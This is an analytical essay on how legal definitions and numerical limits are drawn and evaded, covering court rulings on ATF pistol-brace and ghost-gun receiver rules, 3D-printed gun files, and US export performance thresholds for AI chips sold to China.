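The most detailed criticism came that August from a different appeals court. Judge Steven Grasz (2024), in *Firearms Regulatory Accountability Coalition, Inc. v. Garland*, began with the first step, which concerned surface area. Commenters had asked how much was too much, and the ATF had declined to give a figure. It told the court it wanted to avoid "brightline rules subject to easy circumvention". Grasz replied that the agency had not explained why even a rough range would help people get around the law, and that some who asked for a number might simply want to obey it. He cited an earlier case in which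 a court had rejected the ATF's classification of a hobby-rocket fuel as an explosive. The agency had based that classification on how fast the fuel burned, without saying how fast was too fast.

The ATF suggested only one feature that might keep a brace from counting, a permanent protrusion that would dig into the shooter's shoulder, and Smith remarked that a brace with a spike on the end would presumably pass.

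Grasz also found that the rule did not specify how the ATF would judge marketing or community use. SB Tactical's website had told customers to "stiff-arm the establishment". The ATF took this as an invitation to evade the law, while the company said it described a one-handed shooting stance. Even if the company's explanation was fanciful, Grasz wrote, the rule gave no method for choosing between two readings of an advertisement. The community-use factor was circular, because it determined a gun's likely use from its use. It also did not specify which users were representative, so if Cicero posted a video of himself shooting with the brace strapped to his arm and somebody else posted one of himself shouldering the same gun, the rule gave no way to weigh the two videos. Both appeals courts objected that an owner could become a criminal because of what strangers did or advertised.

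None of these rulings forbids multi-factor tests. Grasz accepted that an agency may weigh many criteria together if it defines and explains them. The courts also did not decide whether a braced pistol is a rifle under the statute, whereas in *Cargill* the Supreme Court ruled on the meaning of "machine gun" itself. The ATF could therefore, in principle, write a better rule.

Judge Stephen Higginson, who dissented from Smith's ruling, thought that the ATF was closing an obvious loophole. He reproduced photographs of the same guns with a brace and with a stock, and the two versions look nearly alike. He also stressed that the law requires registration and does not ban the guns. Judge Don Willett, who agreed with Smith, argued that a brace makes a pistol steadier and harder to conceal, so it is odd to treat the brace as what makes the gun dangerous. Both have a point, because a braced pistol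 is easier to hide than a rifle but harder to hide than the same pistol without the brace. The brace does little harm by the standard of 1934 if buyers would otherwise have carried a plain pistol, but it defeats the barrel limit if they would otherwise have needed a full-length rifle.

### The repeal proposal and the case for published criteria

On May 6, 2026, the ATF proposed to delete the 2023 criteria and return to the statute's text alone. The ATF's web page *Repeal*, updated on November 16, still lists the repeal as a proposal, but the vacated criteria have no force in the meantime.

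Deleting the criteria would not make all braced pistols legal. According to ATF's *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*, whether a braced weapon is intended to be fired from the shoulder is "a factual question" that the agency must settle gun by gun. In March the ATF had told a court that it still enforces the short-barrel rule against some braced pistols. Cassidy and twelve other Republican senators objected and asked the agency to declare that no gun becomes a short-barreled rifle because of a brace. Six Democrats asked the ATF in a comment (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) to keep the 2023 criteria, arguing that case-by-case letters had caused the confusion.

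The ATF has argued both for and against published factors. In 2023 it said that its letters had confused people and that published factors would make its decisions consistent. In *Removing Factoring Criteria for Firearms with Attached “Stabilizing Braces”* (2026) it says that the factors confused people, that each gun is unique, and that a fixed set of factors may not fit the gun being examined. It also concedes that repeal increases the risk to public safety and makes it harder for buyers and makers to know what the law covers.

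The agency weighs this against savings of $144 million a year in paperwork that buyers would no longer have to do. That figure is weak because it assumes 875,000 guns a year, although the estimate elsewhere in the same document is 700,000, and because it measures the savings against a rule that the ATF says it never actively enforced.

Case-by-case classification has an advantage with designs that nobody foresaw, such as the pistol with the forward grip. It works tolerably for a manufacturer, who can send in a sample and wait, but badly for someone who fits a brace to a pistol at home, who risks prison and will probably never write to the ATF. The courts threw out the six factors partly because owners could not apply them, but the remaining statute gives owners even less guidance. The European Commission can also weigh several criteria when it designates AI models, but it has to deal only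 with known developers.

Published numerical criteria, like the worksheet's, seem the better choice when the penalty is this severe. The ATF's worry about circumvention is reasonable, since any maker could have designed a gun to score 3 points. But the maker might have had to shorten the length of pull or wrap the cuff fully around the arm. Both changes make a gun more awkward to fire from the shoulder, so making them to get a low score would also have served part of the law's purpose.

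## Home-made guns and the definition of a receiver

Federal law also has to define when a set of parts becomes a gun. The Gun Control Act of 1968 places duties on people who make, import or deal in "firearms". It defines a firearm as a weapon that uses an explosive to fire a projectile, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. The definition also covers "the frame or receiver of any such weapon". The receiver, usually called the frame on a pistol, is the body that holds the firing parts together. A barrel, trigger or stock on its own does not count as a firearm.

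### Why one part has the serial number

Congress passed the act shortly after the assassinations of Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy. It had found that criminals could too easily get guns, often by mail, that police could not trace. A Congressional Research Service briefing explains that licensed makers and importers must put a serial number on each gun's frame or receiver. Licensed dealers must keep sales records and, since the 1990s, run background checks on private buyers.

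Those records make the serial number useful. When police recover a gun, the ATF asks the maker who bought it and follows the sales to the shop that sold it to the public. The shop's records name the first buyer. The United States has no national register of gun owners, so without a serial number the search usually cannot begin. Even with a number, the search ends at the first buyer, who may have sold or lost the gun years earlier.

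A 1938 law covered "any part or parts" of a gun, but Congress dropped that wording in 1968 because controlling every small part had proved impractical. Marking one part is much cheaper, and the receiver is a sensible choice because owners replace it less often than a barrel. But the system then depends on how the law defines a receiver. Someone can buy a nearly finished receiver that does not legally count as one, finish it, buy the other parts openly, and end up with a working gun that no dealer has recorded.

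### A receiver in two halves

From 1968 to 2022, the ATF's regulations described the receiver as the part that houses the hammer, the bolt or breechblock (which closes the rear of the barrel) and the firing mechanism. No single part of an AR-15 fits that description, because the lower half of its body holds the hammer and trigger and the upper half holds the bolt. The ATF nevertheless long treated the lower half as the receiver, and makers put the serial number there.

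Nobody designed the AR-15 this way to avoid the law, since the rifle is older than the act. The mismatch made little difference for decades, until defense lawyers began to use it. In 2016 a federal judge in San Francisco threw out charges against a man over an AR-15 lower receiver. In 2019 a judge in Southern California tentatively reached the same view in the case of Joseph Roh, whom prosecutors accused of making and selling AR-15s without a license. Prosecutors then offered Roh a deal that let him avoid a lasting conviction, and the view never became a final ruling. Later that year a judge in Ohio dismissed charges against two more men over AR-15 lower receivers.

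A complete AR-15 was still a firearm under these rulings. But if sellers had been willing to rely on the argument, anyone could have bought the two halves separately without a background check. Many pistols also divide these components between parts, and the ATF warned that as many as 90 percent of the guns in the country might have no regulated receiver under this reading.

The ATF revised the definition in 2022, in a rule that also covered kits and unfinished parts. A frame or receiver now needs to house only one key component. For rifles that component is the bolt, which on an AR-15 sits in the upper half. The AR-15's lower half, which the ATF had already classified as the receiver, did not fit this definition, so the rule also said that parts the ATF had already classified would keep their status, and named the lower half as an example.

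A compute threshold that counted only a model's main training run would presumably have a similar weakness if developers began to spread the work over several stages.

### Unfinished receivers and kits

Companies have also done most of the work of making a receiver and left the rest to the customer. For decades the ATF judged such products by how far the work had gone. Judge Andrew Oldham, quoted in TheGunMag, described the ATF's practice as treating a piece of metal as a receiver only after it was 80 percent complete. Sellers advertised "80 percent" receivers, although the ATF said it did not use the term.

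Kits added the remaining parts. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the case that tested the 2022 rule, the Supreme Court described Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contained everything needed for a Glock-type pistol. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit built a gun from it in 21 minutes. Some sellers maintained that kits were not firearms, and so sold them without a license or background checks. Many customers were hobbyists, but the kits also suited people who would have failed a background check. Such a person commits a crime by possessing the finished gun, but police would normally learn of it only after he had built it.

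| Item | Before the 2022 rule | Under the 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Finished receiver | Serial number, records, background check | The same |
| AR-15 lower half | Treated as a receiver, though the wording did not fit | A receiver, by express provision |
| Unfinished receiver | Regulated once the work had gone far enough | Regulated if a buyer can readily finish it |
| Kit for a whole gun | Many sellers treated it as unregulated | Regulated if a buyer can readily make it fire |
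| Gun built at home for personal use | No serial number required | None required, unless a dealer takes the gun into stock |

The rule regulates sellers and leaves it legal to build a gun at home. Federal prosecutors can still charge a private maker who builds guns to sell without a license, or who has a conviction that bars him from owning a gun. More than a dozen states now go further and restrict guns without serial numbers.

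### The "readily" test

The 2022 rule changed the test from how complete a part is to how easily someone can complete it. The ATF lists eight factors for deciding whether a buyer can do so "readily": time, ease, expertise, equipment, availability of other parts, expense, scope of the work and feasibility. The agency may also consider the instructions and tools that a seller supplies. The rule does not cover raw material, such as a plain casting, until it is "clearly identifiable" as an unfinished part of a weapon.

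The new test is better than the old one at catching products that fall just short of the legal definition. Under the old practice, a seller could leave out one operation and then sell the customer whatever made that operation easy. To escape the new test, a seller has to make the work slower or harder, and a kit that takes days and a skilled machinist to finish is much less useful to a criminal who wants a gun quickly.

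The rule sets no time limit, however, and courts have read the word "readily" broadly. In 1973 a federal appeals court held that a disabled machine gun could be "readily" restored, although the work would take an eight-hour day in a properly equipped machine shop. In another case, which the Supreme Court used as its benchmark for kits, the work took less than an hour. The rule's eight factors have no weights, and neither do the six that the ATF adopted for pistol braces the following year.

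### What the Supreme Court upheld

Gun owners and manufacturers sued before the ATF could enforce the rule. They challenged the whole provision rather than its application to particular products, arguing that the 1968 act could never cover a kit or an unfinished receiver, however close to completion. A Texas judge, Reed O'Connor, agreed in 2023, and the appeals court largely did too. In March 2025 the Supreme Court reversed 7–2.

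Justice Neil Gorsuch needed only one kit that met the definition, and he used Polymer80's. The act first requires a "weapon". Gorsuch observed that people often call an unfinished object by the name of the finished one, as when someone talks about the table he has just bought from IKEA. He also noted that the act counts a starter gun as a weapon, even though it fires blanks and its maker blocks the barrel. An ordinary person can convert one to fire bullets in less than an hour with everyday tools. The Polymer80 kit takes no more time or skill to complete, so Gorsuch concluded that it must also pass the "readily" test.

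Gorsuch treated unfinished frames in much the same way. The act requires a serial number on the frame or receiver of every firearm, and some of the things it calls firearms, such as silencers, have no conventional frame. That term must therefore be loose enough to cover unusual and incomplete objects. The ATF had regulated some unfinished receivers for decades, and the challengers told the Court that they had no "quarrel" with that earlier practice. Gorsuch wrote that this concession "all but gives the game away", because the challengers had accepted that the act covers some unfinished parts.

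The challengers' best argument was that Congress says so when it wants to regulate parts. The act's definitions of a silencer and of a "destructive device" both mention combinations of parts, while its definition of an ordinary firearm does not. Gorsuch accepted that the ordinary definition is narrower and does not let the ATF regulate a loose barrel or trigger, but that didn't prove the definition excluded every kit.

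Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that the words "may readily be converted" appear in the definition's clause about weapons but not in its clause about frames and receivers, which suggests that Congress meant finished ones. He also argued that other firearms laws, such as one requiring people to keep guns unloaded in transit, make little sense if a box of parts is a firearm. Gorsuch replied that a silencer cannot be unloaded either, and the act expressly calls silencers firearms. Justice Samuel Alito dissented mainly over procedure, objecting that the majority had judged the challenge by a demanding test that the parties had not properly argued about.

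Thomas's point about the two clauses is grammatically strong, but his reading would let anyone escape the act by leaving a few minutes of work undone. Gorsuch's reading, by contrast, has no clear limit. He compared the problem to a heap of sand, which stops being a heap at some unknown point as someone removes grains. He wrote that some kits may be too incomplete to be weapons, and that later cases would have to decide which. Another worry concerned machine guns, because federal law treats their receivers as machine guns. If "receiver" includes anything that someone can readily turn into one, millions of AR-15 owners might possess illegal machine gun receivers. The government told the Court that AR-15 receivers do not qualify as machine gun receivers, and the majority wrote that its reasoning gave the ATF no power to treat them as such.

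Four justices who had ruled against the ATF on bump stocks nine months earlier ruled for it here, mostly because the statutes differ. The machine gun definition describes what a trigger does, while the 1968 definition includes the words "designed to" and "may readily be converted", which lead a court to consider an object's purpose and how easily it can be converted. The ATF's record also helped. It had reversed its position on bump stocks, but on unfinished receivers it could cite some letters from the early 1990s that took a similar position. Critics still argue that the agency did Congress's job. The Federalist Society's *In Bondi v. VanDerStok, the Supreme Court Missed an Opportunity* notes that Congress had fifty years to cover kits expressly and repeatedly declined.

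California had also sued the ATF, but argued that it still let sellers supply too many unfinished AR-15 receivers without checks. The state won in a lower court. After the Supreme Court's decision, the ATF asked an appeals court to cancel that judgment and send the case back, in its *Status Report and Motion for Further Relief* (2025). The two lawsuits suggest that the rule leaves much to the agency's judgment, since each challenger could plausibly say that the ATF had put the line in the wrong place.

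### What the police figures show

American police sent the ATF about 1,600 guns without serial numbers for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, according to figures Gorsuch cited. The number reached about 27,000 in 2023.

The twelvefold rise in the first four years probably exaggerates the change. The count covers only guns that police chose to submit for tracing, and an officer has little reason to request a trace on a gun with no serial number. As "ghost guns" became a political issue, departments had more reason to look for them and report them. AmmoLand News, a gun-rights outlet, says the count also includes factory guns whose serial numbers had been removed. The 2021 total was only about 4 percent of all the guns the ATF traced that year. Still, better reporting alone is unlikely to explain a rise this large, and the rise fits with the growth in kit sales.

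Evidence on the rule's effect is much thinner. The rule took effect in August 2022, and the ATF could enforce it while the lawsuits continued, except during a short gap in 2023. The national count rose by around 40 percent between 2021 and 2023, far more slowly than before. Police in New York, Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Baltimore reported that their numbers had leveled off or fallen. But gun violence was also falling in those years, several states had passed their own bans, and cities were suing the kit makers. Polymer80, the best-known of them, has gone out of business. Nobody appears to have separated the rule's effect from these other causes, as Koper and colleagues tried to do for the assault weapons ban. Police would also keep finding home-made guns built before 2022 even if sales of unmarked kits had stopped completely.

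### Whether the rule will last

President Trump ordered a review of federal gun regulations in February 2025, but his Justice Department continued to defend this one. The gun-rights group FPC called the order "little more than empty rhetoric" (FPC, 2026).

In April 2026 the government changed course more than once. On April 2 it told Judge O'Connor, who had the case again, in a *Joint Status Report* (2026) that the ATF "plans to take agency action to amend the challenged rule". A week later AmmoLand News reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers had heard the 2022 rule would stay. Within days the same outlet published *DOJ Reverse Course Again on Frames & Receivers Rule, New Rewrite Coming* (2026), in which unnamed sources said a new version would keep the rule's structure and its coverage of plastic frames but exempt certain metal parts. In May, Gun Owners of America and its allies described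 the same sequence to another Texas court in *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Stay* (2026).

The report that no revision was coming was therefore out of date almost immediately. But the ATF has promised less than the later report implied. The April filing states an intention to amend the rule but gives no text or date. On May 7 the agency wrote that its legal review continued and that it would publish a proposal "if changes are needed". The ATF has proposed one related change, to the 2022 rule's requirement that dealers keep their sales records indefinitely. It is considering a limit of 20 or 30 years, according to a law firm's summary, *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction*.

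Most of the plaintiffs agreed to put their case on hold while the ATF decided. But two, the Second Amendment Foundation and Defense Distributed, a company known for its work on printed guns, went ahead with constitutional claims that the Supreme Court had not considered. On August 17, 2026, O'Connor ruled for them, holding that the rule violates the Second Amendment and is too vague to satisfy the Fifth (Reuters, *Biden-era 'ghost guns' restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules*, 2026).

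Josh C reports in *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era 'Ghost Gun' Rule Unconstitutional* that O'Connor found the eight factors vague because they came down to "guesswork and intuition". He argued that an object becomes a gun at "some unknown point" between a block of metal and a finished firearm, and the person working on it can't tell when. This objection is persuasive for a partly machined receiver. It is weaker for a kit with every part in the box, because the Supreme Court had already found that one such kit plainly met the statute. The ATF could have answered much of the objection with a time limit, such as the one-hour figure for starter guns, although sellers would then have designed kits to take slightly longer.

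On the Second Amendment, the government had to show that the rule fits the country's historical tradition. It cited colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder. O'Connor replied that those laws were meant to prevent accidents, and that making one's own gun was "common and indeed foundational". But the rule does not forbid anyone to make a gun. A home builder can buy a finished AR-15 receiver with a serial number from a dealer, for about $40 according to CatOutdoors' *The Ghost Gun Rule Survived the Supreme Court* (2026), and do the rest himself. He can no longer start without a background check, but the Supreme Court has treated conditions on commercial sales as presumptively lawful, which would help the government in an appeal.

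The injunction protects only Defense Distributed and the foundation's present and future members, and only for four of the company's products. The same unfinished receiver can therefore be a firearm or an unregulated part, depending on whether the buyer has joined the foundation. Everytown Law, a gun control group, called for an appeal, and Gun Owners of America urged the government not to file one.

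### Printed guns and design files

The 1968 act relies on gun sellers, but someone who 3D-prints a frame at home can avoid them by buying plastic and downloading a file, neither of which is a firearm under federal law. A separate 1988 law bans guns that metal detectors cannot find, but most printed guns still use some factory-made metal parts. Interest in printed guns grew after December 2024, when police said they had found a partly printed pistol on the man charged with killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare.

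Governments first tried to control the files. In 2013 Defense Distributed posted the design of a printable pistol online. The State Department ordered the company to take the file down, arguing that publishing it amounted to exporting weapons data, but people had already downloaded it about 100,000 times. The company sued, and the government settled in 2018. New Jersey then made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who is not a licensed manufacturer.

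Defense Distributed argues that a design file is speech, like a blueprint or a book about gunsmithing, and that the First Amendment protects it. States reply that a person learns from a blueprint, whereas a printer can follow a file for someone who understands nothing in it. In a 2001 case about software that unlocked DVDs, a federal appeals court held that code is speech but that the government may regulate what the code does. That approach is reasonable but hard to apply to a gun file, because an engineer can read the design from the same numbers that drive the printer.

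In February 2026, another appeals court ruled against Defense Distributed in the New Jersey case. The company has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, according to the docket for *No. 26-184* (2026). Even if the state wins, its law may do little to limit access, since copies of the gun files are on servers in many countries, and people who try to recall a downloadable AI model have the same problem.

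Recent state laws cover possession, printers and parts as well as files. AmmoLand News reports that Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, signed a ghost gun ban in 2026 with no exemption for guns people already own. A 2025 California law makes it easier to hold people liable for helping others make illegal guns, including by supplying code. Another, passed the same year, will require people to buy gun barrels through a licensed dealer. This in effect adds a second regulated part, and the barrel is a good choice because it is much harder to print than a frame.

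New York has tried to stop 3D printers from making guns, through a law discussed in *What This Week's Texas Ruling Means* (Schwaar, 2026). Such a law has to define a gun part in terms that software can apply to a shape, but a single gun part can look like a bracket or a piece of plumbing. A filter strict enough to catch most gun parts would therefore also block many harmless jobs. Hobbyists also build their own printers and write the software for them, so home-built printers pose the same problem for the state as home-made guns.

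O'Connor's ruling does not bind judges in New York or make printed guns legal. But he thinks the Second Amendment protects making a gun at home. If other courts adopted that view, it would threaten state bans on home manufacture more than it would threaten the federal rule, which leaves home manufacture legal.

### Importing parts with two uses

In 2026 the ATF also proposed to loosen a rule about parts. The 1968 act bans importing guns unsuited to sport and "any frame, receiver, or barrel" of such guns. Without the ban on parts, an importer could take a banned rifle apart abroad and reassemble it in the United States.

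Many barrels fit both a banned rifle and a sporting one. In 2005 the ATF decided that importers could bring in such a barrel only to assemble a gun that was importable. In practice it also considered the gun the barrel had come from, and refused permits for barrels taken from military rifles. The agency withdrew that policy for barrels in June 2025. The new proposal, published in the Federal Register, would write the change into the regulations and extend it to frames and receivers. Importers could bring in a part if at least one sporting gun uses it, whatever gun it came from. After import, the owner could use it to build a gun that is not suitable for sport, while obeying the other laws on assembly.

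The ATF's reason is that guns have become modular, so parts with two uses are a much larger share of the market than in 2005. This is true, and a ban on every part that might go into a military-style rifle would now block much ordinary trade. But modular design also makes it easier to get a banned rifle into the country in pieces. The main remaining safeguard is a law against assembling, from imported parts, a semi-automatic rifle identical to one banned from import. An existing regulation applies that law by allowing a rifle up to ten imported parts from a list of twenty, so a builder can comply by using enough American ones.

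Whether a part with several uses is restricted depends almost entirely on which test the law applies. The import proposal is about as lenient as the machine gun law's clause on conversion parts, because a single sporting use is enough to admit a part. It would let importers bring in standard AR-15 and AK receivers. The ATF's example of a receiver that would still be barred is the one from the Lahti, a 20-millimeter anti-tank rifle.

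## Performance limits on exported AI chips

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and defines those chips by numerical performance limits. Sellers need a license to export chips that exceed the limits, and for most of their history officials have reviewed applications for China under a "presumption of denial". A chip maker whose product exceeds the limits therefore loses the sale, as a gun maker does under a ban, and has a strong reason to design around them. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has repeatedly designed products to fall just below the limits.

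### Two conditions in the rule of 2022

The limits first appeared in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. The bureau announced the rule on October 7, 2022, to keep China from using American chips for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. A chip needed a license if it had a processing performance of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

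Processing performance was the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. A chip can do more operations a second on shorter, less precise numbers, and the multiplication cancels that advantage. In the rule's example, a chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a processing performance of 4,800.

Connection speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. The chips constantly exchange partial results, and a slow connection leaves them waiting for each other.

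The two numbers closely match Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI, which had a performance of 4,992 and a connection speed of exactly 600. Its successor, the H100, exceeded both by a wide margin. But a chip needed a license only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the rule by reducing either a chip's performance or its connection speed. By November 2022 it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connection speed cut to 400. In 2023 it added the H800, an H100 with the same reduced speed. Both kept the full processing performance of the original chips, and neither needed a license.

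Connection speed, unlike the bayonet mount that gun makers removed in 1994, did affect the capability that worried the government. But engineers could make up for much of the loss by arranging the work so that the chips exchanged less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported that it had trained its V3 model, one of the strongest open-weight models of late 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months.

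### Performance density replaces connection speed

Commerce revised the limits on October 17, 2023. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) acknowledged that chips outside the first rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Commerce dropped connection speed as a condition, so high processing performance alone was now enough to require a license. A press release from the bureau attributed the change to public comments, recent technology and a review of the first rule's effects.

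The office also rewrote the measure of performance, because companies had found several ways to calculate the old one, and added a measure of how tightly a maker packs that performance onto the silicon:

- Total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length
- Performance density = total processing performance ÷ applicable die area

MacTOPS is the highest number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that a chip can theoretically perform in a second. The formula doubles it because the industry counts each step as two operations, so twice MacTOPS usually equals the speed on the maker's data sheet. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Extra speed from skipping zeros in the data does not count, and leaving it out halves the speed Nvidia advertises for the H100. The applicable die area is the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's logic silicon made with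 the three-dimensional transistors found in advanced chips.

Without a limit on performance density, a company could have replaced one large restricted chip with several small ones that did the same work together. An H100 cut into quarters, for example, would yield four chips with a performance of about 3,960 each, below the limit of 4,800. But each quarter would have the same performance density as the whole chip, so it would still need a license. The density limit applies only to chips with a performance of at least 1,600, so a tenth of an H100, at 1,583, would be exempt. That gap is probably tolerable, because a buyer would need ten times as many chips and many more connections between them.

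Under the 2023 rule, a data center chip needed a license if its performance was at least 4,800, or if its performance was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A company could export some weaker chips without a license if it notified the government and the government did not object within 25 days. These chips had either a performance between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or a performance of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92.

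### Where each chip fell

The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives a total processing performance of 4,992, and dividing that by the chip's area of 826 square millimeters gives a density of 6.04. The H100 performs 989.5 trillion of these operations a second on 814 square millimeters, so its total processing performance is 15,832 and its density is 19.4. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 revision, has the same area as the H100 but performs 148 trillion operations a second, so its total processing performance is 2,368 and its density is 2.9.

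| Chip | Connection speed (GB per second) | Total processing performance | Performance density | License for China under the 2022 rule? | License for China under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.04 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | 15,832 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No (not yet on sale) | No |

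The H20 came within 1.4 percent of the 2,400 performance limit, and its density was a little below 3.2, so Nvidia did not even have to notify the government. The chip is essentially an H100 with most of its processing capacity missing. Because the formula counts the whole area of the silicon, a large chip with little processing capacity has a low density. At the H20's size, the density limit would have allowed a performance of about 2,600, so the 2,400 limit determined the design.

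Nvidia did something similar with a graphics card for video games. The 2023 rule exempted chips that were not "designed or marketed" for data centers, provided their performance was below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 was at about 5,300, and in December 2023 the company introduced a version for China, the 4090 D, at about 4,700. The words "designed or marketed" make the rule depend partly on a chip's purpose, much as the treatment of a braced pistol depended on whether its maker intended it to be fired from the shoulder, but a chip's purpose matters for this exemption only if its performance is below 4,800.

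The H20 was a much weaker chip for training than the H800. A buyer needed almost seven H20s to match the rated performance of one H100, plus the extra electricity and space to run them. But the H20 had faster memory than the H100 and the same connection speed, which the government no longer restricted. Memory speed often matters more than processing speed for inference, which means running a finished model, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again and again as the model writes an answer. The H20 could therefore compete with the H100 for inference. This was definitional drift, because the 2023 limits were based on what mattered most for training, while companies were using a growing share of their computing for inference.

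Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around the performance limit in a way that let China do AI, she would "control it the very next day." That month she also said that Nvidia should sell China AI chips for ordinary commercial uses. The H20 went on sale in 2024 and did not need an export license until after she left office.

### The government bargains over chips

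In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or connection speed. Officials were bringing back connection speed, which the 2023 revision had dropped as a measure, and adding memory speed, which it had missed. They imposed the requirement by writing to the company, without publishing a new rule.

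The restriction lasted three months. As Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and Chinese regulators began discouraging companies from buying the chip. The H20's legal status had changed twice in 2025, although its performance and the published limits had stayed the same.

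On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the government would allow sales of the far more powerful Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, with larger and faster memory. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China*, a forum post critical of the decision, calls the H200 six times as powerful as the H20 and attributes the decision to Nvidia's lobbying.

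The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026. Chips still need a license for China, but officials now consider applications case by case if the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by the data center company Introl, calculates that AMD's MI325X has a total processing performance of 20,800. The government appears to have set the new limit to fit AMD's chip, whereas Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit an earlier limit.

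The new rule also has conditions that would have made the earlier redesigns harder. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and the applicant must explain any change to its specifications since launch. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, whereas the earlier rules took a chip's speed from the highest figure in the maker's manual or brochure. Sales to China may not exceed half the number of units shipped to US customers. That condition matters because per-chip limits do not restrict how many chips a buyer can have. In 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia would sell more than a million H20s in China that year, which together would have had the rated performance of about 150,000 H100s.

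Few H200s have reached China so far. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control office, told a House committee in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then, China was a bigger obstacle to the sales than Washington. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. China was admitting the chips only case by case, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Each company's allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips.

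### Rented chips and chips made elsewhere

A license requirement for shipping chips to China does not cover a Chinese company that rents time on the same chips in another country. This is decomposition by owner, because one company owns the chip and another uses it, and no restricted export to China takes place. Commerce described the practice in its 2023 rule and asked cloud companies for comments on how to regulate it.

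The current rule, which took three more years, has been in force since November 19, 2026. A briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips for data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also restores license requirements for a wider group of countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it, which is unusual for a technical regulation.

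The November rule also affects chips that Chinese companies design themselves and send to foreign factories. The limits cover many advanced chips that use American technology, wherever they are made, and a designer could avoid a license by understating a chip's performance. Factories must therefore presume that an advanced chip from a designer without government approval is over the limit, and the new rule leaves them fewer ways to rebut that presumption. Gun law has rarely put the burden of proof on the maker in this way. That burden makes it less useful to design a chip just under the limit.

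None of these rules apply to a chip that a Chinese company designs and makes in China without American technology. Such a chip is the closest equivalent of a home-built gun, though making the chip requires an entire industry. James reports that domestic chips now dominate the Chinese market.

### How long the limits held

Nvidia was offering a legal substitute about a month after the 2022 limits, and the government took a year to close the gap. The 2023 limits worked better. Nvidia was selling the H20 within months, but to make it legal the company had to give it 85 percent less processing performance than the H800, and the government did not restrict it for about 18 months after the revision.

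A year is very quick by the standard of gun law. The ATF took nine years to add large magazines to its import test, and California took ten to deal with the bullet button. Commerce could move faster because Congress has exempted export rules from the requirement to propose a rule and take comments first, which helped defeat the ATF's rule on pistol braces. Commerce has also argued against long delays before a rule takes effect, because buyers in China would use the time to stockpile chips. Chips they had already bought stayed in use, as magazines made before 1994 did, but chips go out of date much sooner. Other regulators could not count on the same speed, since a rule for AI developers inside the United States would normally require public comment.

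Bargaining undid most of what revision had achieved in law, but revision has so far had more effect on which chips were delivered. The 2023 revision cut the performance of the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy without a license from 15,832 to 2,368. The bargain of December 2025 made a performance of 15,832 available again in the H200, which also has the connection speed that the H800 lacked, though only with a license and a fee. Revision has mattered more for deliveries because Nvidia sold the H800 and then the H20 in large numbers, while the H200 has barely arrived.

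### Did the cut-down chips serve the policy?

Those who think so argue that a limit is supposed to leave something legal. Chinese buyers got weaker chips than American ones, Nvidia earned money to spend on research, and Chinese developers kept writing software for American hardware instead of helping Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, improve its own. Kessler has made a similar case for the H200. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes him saying that sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

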